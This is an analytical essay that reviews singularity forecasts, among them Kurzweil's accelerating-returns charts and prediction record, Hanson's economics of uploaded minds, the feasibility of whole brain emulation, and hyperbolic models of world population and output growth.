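Kurzweil also drew on a history much longer than that of computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and modern humans hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread in a few years. The "countdown" charts in *The Singularity Is Near* plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly along a straight line that runs down to the present.

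Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected turning points in evolution and history from various sources. Modis thought the growth of complexity fitted an S-curve with the present about halfway up, which implies that progress will level off. Sandberg recounts that Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Kurzweil answered the charge that such lists favour recent events by saying that he had combined fifteen of them, from different thinkers and reference works, so the trend could not be due to one person's bias. Modis objected in 2006 that the data sets were not independent, and criticised Kurzweil's method and the general assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

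Modis has the stronger argument. Combining lists cancels out the quirks of individual compilers but not a bias they share, and they very probably share one. As Sandberg notes, people have more information about recent times and tend to find recent events more dramatic. Someone who compiled such a list in 1500, with the last few generations in detail and the remote past in outline, would have found progress accelerating towards 1500.

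The design of the charts makes this worse. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event, so an event from a century ago can be followed by a gap of at most a century. All the points therefore have to lie on or below a diagonal that slopes down to the present, and a list with a few entries from each era will tend to look like a straight line. A line parallel to that diagonal would mean that the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before the present and reach zero today, which is not exponential growth.

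### How the predictions have fared

The accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions is usually given as 86%, a figure that comes from his own count. His associate Peter Diamandis repeats it in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. Outsiders have arrived at much lower figures. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among its case studies. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong judged the book's predictions for 2009 to be right about as often as wrong.

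Armstrong later divided the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate how true each was in 2019 on a five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned ratings, and 24 rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

Some of the gap between 86% and these figures comes from how people score the predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the write-up of the 2009 results, pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. A sentence of the form "X is Y" could also mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. And a simple percentage gives a remark about the continuing problem of an underclass, which the volunteers rated the most accurate, the same weight as a forecast about computers.

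The kinds of mistake Kurzweil made are more informative than the percentage. All five statements that every assessor rated false concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people mistake them for physical presence, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. His predictions were least accurate for devices that connect closely to people's bodies and that many people choose to use, and the merger of 2045 requires such a device.

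His forecast of computing prices was also too optimistic. He told Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second. That is 1.35 × 10^14 per second for $1,000, about a seventy-fourth of what he had forecast for 2023 and a level his curve had predicted for 2017. The forecast already assumed circuits specialised for neural networks, at no more than a hundredth of the usual cost, so the arrival of AI chips doesn't make up the shortfall.

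The second exponential seems to have disappeared. On the fitted curve, computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives 11,200-fold, and a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. In the Science Friday interview he called his graph "an absolutely straight line", although in 2001 his important discovery had been that it curved. He had meanwhile lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, from 10^16 to 10^14, and $1,000 bought the equivalent of a brain in 2023 only by the new estimate.

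The forecast of human-level AI in 2029 has done much better. Kurzweil recalled on Science Friday that when experts met at Stanford to discuss it, their average estimate was a hundred years. According to *The Singularity is Nearer*, a 2018 survey of AI experts still pointed to about 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. The date looks reasonable given how steeply AI ability has risen since then, and almost nobody else would have said so in 1999. The forecast is weaker support for his method, since computing per dollar fell far short of his curve. AI stayed on schedule because developers spent much more and found better algorithms.

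He still held to 2029 in an interview with Diamandis in January 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that Elon Musk's date of 2026 was too early to convince people, but that 2027 or 2028 might convince them. He had also raised his standard for human-level AI. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he now thought that an AI that passed the Turing test would only match an ordinary person, and that human-level AI should have expertise in thousands of fields and be able to combine insights from them.

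Kurzweil also kept the 2045 date, but estimates of the expected increase in intelligence vary. Lifeboat Foundation gives a thousandfold, while the 2024 figure is a millionfold. The difference is about ten doublings, or thirteen years at his rate of one doubling every sixteen months.

The original calculation no longer gives 2045 either. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months from its 2023 level, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2076. Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power reduces the total for ten billion people to 10^24 and moves the date to about 2067. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward only another four years or so. Kurzweil could reply that superhuman AI in the 2030s will speed up everything else, including work on chips and nanobots. That may be true, but it is Good's argument about an intelligence explosion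 and would need its own evidence.

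## Hanson: an economy of uploaded minds

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected the software for human-level AI to follow fairly soon after the hardware. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, suspected that designing a mind was one of the hardest tasks people would ever attempt. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if computers became as powerful as the brain before anyone knew how to program them to think. He thought people might be able to copy the human-level software already in the brain without understanding it.

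Programmers do something similar when they port a program to a new kind of computer. They need to understand the language the program is written in, but not how the program works. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of its smallest working parts.

To upload a mind, neuroscientists would first have to learn how each kind of brain part (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes in response to signals from its neighbours. Technicians would then take apart a particular brain, recording every part, its state and its connections, and a computer would run models of all the parts together. If the models were good enough, the whole would react to what it saw and heard much as the original person would. Hanson thought such models should exist because physical influences in the brain are local and brains cope well with small disturbances. An upload would also need at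 least crude eyes, ears and hands, since a mind cut off from the world would probably go mad.

### The contract lawyer

The economic consequences come mainly from copying. Copying an upload's complete state to a second computer creates a new upload with all the skills and memories of the first. A copied lawyer can start work at once, without the more than twenty years of upbringing and training that a human lawyer needs. The number of lawyers can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers and investors will pay for them.

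Hanson considered an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, she might agree even if the copy had to start life in debt for its own brain and body.

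As an invented example, suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that an upload's hardware costs $15,000 a year in loan payments and electricity, and that she would find life worth living with $5,000 left over. A copy would earn $80,000 more than the $20,000 she needs, so she agrees to be copied, and her copies agree when they get the same offer. The extra lawyers push the wage down, and she stops agreeing only when it reaches $20,000. If another equally good upload is content with $1,000 left over, copying continues until the wage is $16,000, and most contract lawyers are copies of that upload. Many of the original human lawyers have lost their jobs, although there are more contract lawyers than ever. When hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls again.

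This outcome would follow even if most people refused to take part. It requires only a few willing uploads, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Lenders would favor capable people with modest demands, who are the most likely to repay, and the population would soon consist largely of uploads who value life even when it is hard. Hanson described this as the return of Darwinian evolution to human affairs. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since they would keep leisure and comfort that made them more productive in the long run.

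Total wealth would rise because far more workers would be producing things. The gains would go to people who owned land, shares or loans to uploads. Humans who owned a typical share of all assets could stop working and still get richer, but those who had only their labor would be ruined. Hanson therefore advised readers to diversify their assets. He thought that if governments had to act, they should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, though he admitted that political systems often fail to make such bargains.

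### From complement to substitute

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), turned the argument into a standard model of economic growth. It covers any machine that can do human work, and his announcement of it, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, mentions "uploads or AIs". The simplest version starts from

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where Y is the world's yearly output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters: 1% more labour raises output by α%. They add up to less than one, so doubling every input doesn't quite double output. Labour is the sum of human workers and intelligent machines, L = H + U.

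While intelligent machines are too expensive, U is zero. Ordinary computers then complement human labour by making each worker more productive, and the competitive wage, αY/H, rises with output per person. As computers get cheaper, there comes a point at which a machine worker earns its buyer as much as an ordinary computer does. Investors then buy both, and competition ties the wage to the price of computers:

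wage = (I + p) · P

P is the price of a computer, I the interest rate and p the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. A buyer has to recover the interest on the purchase and the value the computer loses as cheaper machines come out. If I and p are constant, the wage for both humans and machines falls exactly as fast as P, even though the same technology had been raising wages before.

The economy grows at the rate

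g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population. Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and n = 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years, so that p is about 34.7%. Before the transition this gives

g = (1% + 0.375% + 0.69%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year,

and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards machines take over labour's role, which removes the αn term and raises γ from 0.02 to 0.27:

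g = (1% + 9.36%) / 0.23 = 45% a year,

and output doubles every 18 months. Part of the increase comes from the numerator, because the main input to production now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The rest comes from the smaller denominator: the economy can spend its output on making more workers, which it could not do when every worker had to be born.

Hanson meant these figures to be conservative, and small changes to the model alter them a good deal. If customers insist on human service in jobs that account for 5% of output, the doubling time is 27 months and human wages rise with the economy again. If technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.24 is enough to make growth keep accelerating instead of holding steady. The model also leaves out delays that would slow growth, since its factories can produce any kind of capital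 instantly. It shows fairly convincingly that cheap substitutes for workers would raise growth and lower wages, but the 18-month doubling time is only an illustration.

Hanson's model does not determine how well humans would live. When a reader objected that it implied poverty for all, Hanson replied that his results allowed anything from humans getting all the consumption to humans getting no more per head than the machines.

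### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described the resulting society in detail. He assumed that uploads, which he called ems, would become cheap within perhaps a century, and applied textbook economics, physics and social science to subjects ranging from cooling pipes to courtship.

The first uploads in the book run at about human speed, but most soon run much faster. The abstract of the chapter *Variations* puts the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go 15 kilometres and back. At 1,000 times human speed, that feels like a tenth of a second, about the longest delay people can tolerate in conversation. Uploads who work together therefore need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other, and Hanson expected them to crowd into a few dense, hot cities.

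Hanson expected that by the time technicians had scanned a thousand people, competition would have pushed nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. Short-lived copies would do much of the work. They would start the day with the original's memories and retire or end when the task was done.

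Hanson expected this economy to double every few weeks. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, gives his baseline doubling time as a month, compared with about 15 years today. He based the estimate partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in machines, and partly on his growth modes, the long eras in which the world economy has doubled at a roughly constant rate. The factory comparison probably overstates how fast the economy could grow, because an economy can double only as fast as its slowest essential part, and a chip factory takes years to build.

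Hanson thought the era might last only a year or two by the calendar before something stranger replaced it. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply the economy about 17 million times, and in that year or two an upload running at the common speed would experience one or two thousand years. Humans could no longer earn wages, but those with investments would become very rich. Their position would resemble that of today's retirees, who are seldom robbed or killed. This is one of the less secure parts of the forecast, because the uploads' institutions would have to keep protecting the property of a slow and unproductive minority for what the uploads would experience as a thousand years or more.

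### Fast, but still human

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed is weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. It reaches the same kind of conclusions as the person it was copied from, but sooner, because engineers who copy a brain without understanding it cannot redesign it. They can change its speed, make more copies, and perhaps find some useful adjustments comparable to the effects of drugs. Hanson thought the upload era would end when people learned enough to redesign minds, for example by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds, or when they wrote human-level AI from scratch. He found it particularly hard to see beyond that point.

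Hanson's uploads have human motives, so economics and psychology still apply to them. This let him make detailed predictions about a world that Vinge had called unknowable.

The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so one at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as a thousand at human speed and does about as much work. Fast uploads have the advantage in work that must be done in sequence, such as managing a project or writing a large program.

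Research on AI might be another such case. If so, the upload era could end almost as soon as it began. Hanson's blog post *Researcher returns diminish* describes the argument for this. A million uploads of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average one and running a million times faster than a human, would do a hundred billion times as much research as the thousand or so people in the field. Hanson replies that adding researchers yields less and less. The example also assumes an enormous amount of hardware. A million uploads at a million times human speed cost as much as a trillion at human speed, and the economy would have to double many times before anyone could afford that for one research programme.

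### What an upload would require

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford brought together neuroscientists, computer scientists and others to work out what uploading would take. The resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces its internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one.

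Brain emulation is possible only if a simulation can leave out details below some level and still reproduce the brain's behavior. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces its bits without modeling the exact currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, however, a simulation that leaves out the smallest eddies eventually gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains are more like computers in this respect, and acknowledged that uploading would be infeasible if they are not.

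*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough, and that this would require scanning the brain at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The table shows the computing requirements for each of these three levels and when $1 million might buy enough processing power. The earlier date follows the price trend of supercomputers and the later one that of ordinary computers.

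| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |

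Even level 4 needs 10,000 times the computing power of Moravec's 1998 estimate, which was not meant for uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human uploads should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower price trend, meeting that date requires a project with about $1 billion to spend on computers, which would bring the date forward from 2068 to 2049.

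Computer prices have since followed a path between the two trends. In 2020, 10^18 operations per second would have taken 10,000 V100 chips, at a cost of about $100 million. If prices halve every two and a half years, that falls to $1 million in about 2037. These dates are for hardware only. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress in scanning and in interpreting the scans was much harder to forecast, since few people worked on it and it had little commercial value.

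### Worms, flies and mice

Scientists have made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. The first such map, or connectome, described a worm one millimetre long and took 15 years. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. The largest dense map of mammalian brain tissue, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

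| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples, in patients |

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The most detailed assessment from 2026, the LessWrong forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that the imaging alone would cost only about $100 billion with electron microscopes, or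 perhaps $4 billion with a newer technique that swells the tissue until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Most of the remaining cost is for tracing and checking, which better AI could do.

Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that paying for brain scans won't be enough to produce emulations. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated the animal. In 2023 a team led by Francesco Randi stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the diagram predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. BAAIWorm, the best current model of the whole animal, crawls in a realistic zigzag, but it cannot learn because its synapses never change, and it does not represent any particular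 worm.

One of Hanson's workers would be seriously defective if its synapses could not change. The LessWrong essay argues that such an upload might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not form new memories. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from moment to moment, but much less well how its connections change over hours and days. Microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change across a living brain. If modellers got the rules for these changes slightly wrong, the upload might be recognisable as the original person but have different moods and learn differently. Hanson's comparison with porting software is therefore too optimistic for now, because neuroscientists do not yet have as full a description of neurons as programmers have of the language they port from.

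The first uploads would also be very expensive to run. The essay estimates that one upload at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026, equal to about 40 million H100s, could run about 2,000 uploads if they did nothing else. Even if a chip cost only $1 an hour to rent, a typical upload would cost $20,000 an hour. Hardware would have to become a thousand times cheaper before uploads could compete with people who earn $20 an hour. If prices halve every two and a half years, that would take about 25 years.

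Whether this leads to a gradual transition depends on which technology is ready last. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that if cheap computers come last, people will see the change coming and it will spread broadly. If good models of brain cells come last, a laboratory breakthrough could surprise the world when suitable computers are already plentiful. The state of neuroscience makes the surprise more likely. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

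### AI is arriving first

Hanson judged in 2016 that AI would be less than halfway to human level when uploads arrived. He had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced towards human level in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. His judgment now looks badly wrong, because by METR's measure AI models can already do many tasks that take skilled people more than a day, while the most advanced emulation project is still working on a worm. The LessWrong essay predicts human-level AI within five to ten years. It estimates that human uploads would take at least about another year, even with superhuman AI to help, because technicians would still have to prepare tissue, scan it and test the method on mice.

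A defender of Hanson could reply that the 1998 model does not depend on uploads. AI systems already have the property that matters most in that model, because once a system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. If AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, the model's argument about wages and growth applies to AI too.

The reply works for the economics in *The Age of Em* but not for its account of society. Hanson could describe the families, loyalties and working habits of uploads because they were copies of people, and an AI built by other means need not have any of them. Uploads that arrived after human-level AI would also find little demand for their labour. Hanson made this point in 1994, when he compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave little reason to work.

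### Learning from an unfinished map

Research on uploading might also produce a competing technology. Neuroscientists may discover how some of the brain's circuits work long before anyone can copy a whole brain, and engineers could use those findings to build a brain-like AI that is not a copy of any person. Sandberg and Bostrom listed pattern recognition and AI among the likely uses of partial results.

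They also gave the best answer to the objection, which is that someone could in principle know all of a brain's parts and connections, and how each part responds, without understanding why the brain is organised as it is or how it produces intelligence. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate, and Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that researchers would need some understanding of brain functions to recognise which data matter and to test the results. A working upload would also be an ideal subject for experiments, so even if uploads came first, brain-like AI might soon follow and cut Hanson's era short.

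So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. Automated tracing made the fly connectome possible, while leading AI models were developed without connectomes. The LessWrong essay estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day.

### Refusing or restricting copies

Individual refusal to be copied is a weak obstacle because copies of those who agree soon outnumber those who refuse, as the contract lawyer example illustrates. In 1998 a reader objected to Hanson that people might not want thousands of copies of themselves, but partly answered the objection by adding that one willing person is enough.

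The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. When the two debated it in 2006, Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition and guarantee everyone an income. Hanson answered that the only way to keep uploads' wages well above the cost of making an upload was to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing, with population controls far harsher than China's. He also objected that taxing uploads to support unemployed humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, because humans would have much higher incomes than uploads.

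Hughes's guaranteed income does not require a limit on copying, and owners of capital could pay for it, so Hanson's answer is mainly an objection to attempts to protect wages. He also argued against bans because, without a world government or strong treaties, some country would eventually allow uploading. By then, cheaper hardware would make the change more sudden and give the first uploads a bigger lead. In *The Age of Em* he accepted that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thought the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

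The cost estimates from 2026 suggest that enforcement would be easier at first than Hanson expected. As long as an upload needs tens of thousands of chips, only governments and large companies can run one, and inspectors would know which buildings to visit. That advantage disappears as hardware gets cheaper. If a ban collapsed after twenty years, there would be a large hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than the existing uploads used, and the number of uploads could jump suddenly.

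## Curves fitted to world population and output

Hanson based the growth rate of his upload economy partly on economic history. Other researchers have used the same kind of history to predict a break in human affairs without saying which technology would cause it. They fit a curve to estimates of world population or output going back thousands of years and extend it into the future.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

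In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster's group thought people might be different, since they can communicate and work together, so that a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. Their best fit was

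N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. This is the hyperbolic growth of the first section, with dN/dt almost exactly proportional to N². The typical error was about 7%, and N becomes infinite in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, took their choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking.

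| Date | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

For more than three decades after 1960, the world's population was larger than the curve predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a later comparison with the data, puts the break from the curve at around 2000.

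The growth rate had started falling much earlier, after peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman notes that it had halved by 2020. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the forecast date, which gives 1.7% in 1968 and 2.5% in 1987, when the actual rate was below 2%. Anyone checking the growth rate instead of the population total would have seen the forecast failing by the early 1980s.

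Population growth stopped accelerating because women had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Following the economist Oded Galor, Roodman thinks better technology raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each.

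### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's group had only a loose argument for why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer gave a better one in 1993. A farmer who uses a new plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so one inventor can make everybody more productive. A larger population contains more potential inventors. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because families grew until incomes fell back to subsistence.

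Sandberg gives a simple version of the model. Output Y depends on technology A and population L:

Y = Y0·(A·L)^(1−α)

Here α lies between 0 and 1. It is above zero because land is limited, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Income per person stays at the subsistence level ȳ:

Y/L = ȳ

Each person has the same small chance of improving on existing technology, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

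dA/dt = B·L·A

Putting the first equation into the second gives L^α = (Y0/ȳ)·A^(1−α), so population is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, for example, doubling the level of technology allows four times as many people to live. The growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times the growth rate of technology, which is B·L. Multiplying by L gives

dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)·B·L²

Population growth is proportional to the square of population, which is almost exactly what von Foerster's group found. Each doubling takes half the time left before population would become infinite.

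Kremer tested the model's prediction that the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, using population estimates going back a million years. In data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, reasonably close to the 1 that the model requires. Roodman objects that Kremer's statistics treat the random shocks in each interval as if they had no further effects. A plague early in a century lowers growth for the rest of it, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

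Some evidence for Kremer's model doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years, and technology advanced fastest in the regions with the most people, as the model implies. But these are only four cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The model's second equation is the part that has clearly failed. Incomes have risen far above subsistence, and richer families have fewer children, so more output no longer produces more people. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that this explains why growth has not accelerated since about 1880. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth accelerates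 in the same models if more output once again produces more minds, which AI might make possible.

### Johansen and Sornette: 2052

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Johansen and Sornette looked for a common singularity date in United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790.

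A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to population reached infinity in 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, a pattern they had also found before stock-market crashes. The best fit moved to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. To test how much the result depended on particular data points, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the series, most with a few points removed from one end. Seven gave dates within 2052 ± 10 years, and the exception was the series that stopped in 1970. A fit to the Dow Jones average gave 2053.

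This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The formula with oscillations has seven adjustable quantities, and there are few population figures to fit it to, many of which have been statistically smoothed. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits because the parameters fell outside the ranges they expected from earlier crashes. The best remaining fit put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, a forecast they advised readers to treat very sceptically. The Dow ended 2020 just above 30,000 and first closed above 40,000 in 2024.

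Johansen and Sornette did not expect infinite population or wealth. In physics, a singularity in an equation often marks an abrupt change of regime, as when water boils, and friction or the finite size of the system keeps the real quantity finite. In the ideal equations, for example, a coin spinning on a table would end up wobbling infinitely fast, but friction stops it first. On this view, the fall in population growth since 1970 was a sign that the transition had begun, about 80 years before the calculated date. This reply makes the theory harder to test, because acceleration and deceleration now both count in its favour. The theory could still be wrong about what follows, but the outcomes they listed ranged from a severe recession to an ecologically balanced society to the colonisation of other planets.

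### Roodman: 2047

Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used output instead of population because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His main series, in 1990 dollars, runs from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

His model adds chance to the hyperbolic curve. Informally,

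growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s a constant and δ a steady gain or loss such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%. He then ran the model thousands of times to produce alternative histories. In some the economy takes off before 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

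Starting from the output of 2019, Roodman's model gives only about a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043.

These dates account for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether it is the right model, and Roodman found problems when he tested it. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. Output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman's plain hyperbolic curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would have required average growth of about 11% a year from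 2019, while the world economy has grown at roughly 3%.

The date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity also depends heavily on which centuries it is fitted to. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth between about 0 and 500 CE implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the later twentieth century.

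Roodman nevertheless thought that dismissing the result would be a mistake, because ordinary economics explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In his example, one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, each input rises from two to six in the next generation, and output rises to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this only by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates whatever happens to the economy.

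The same feedback can also drive decline. When Roodman's model included natural resources that production uses up, explosive growth exhausted them and output collapsed. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration. These conclusions are much easier to defend than the date of 2047.

### Hanson's growth modes

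Hanson (1998) described the same history as a series of growth modes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised several times up to December 2000, used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He proposed that the economy usually grows exponentially, at a steady rate, and on rare occasions switches to a much faster mode. Perhaps each new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density.

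Hanson combined two modes with outputs x and y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, the total is close to whichever output is larger, so the switch between modes is sharp, while a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which compete for the same land and labour, and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which help each other.

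| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The first row is only for comparison, since it measures brain size rather than economic output. No one has observed the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he attributed the difference to a slow transition to industry that was only half complete. There has been little sign of the second half since then, as world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

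Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144, 152 or 246 gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed that a mode ends after the economy has doubled a certain number of times. Hunting accounted for 8.9 doublings of output and farming for 7.6, but industry had already accounted for more than 9.2, so the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gives 2072, and a different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode would probably arrive within a century. He did not need to identify its cause, though he mentioned machines that replace human labour, and later made uploads his main candidate.

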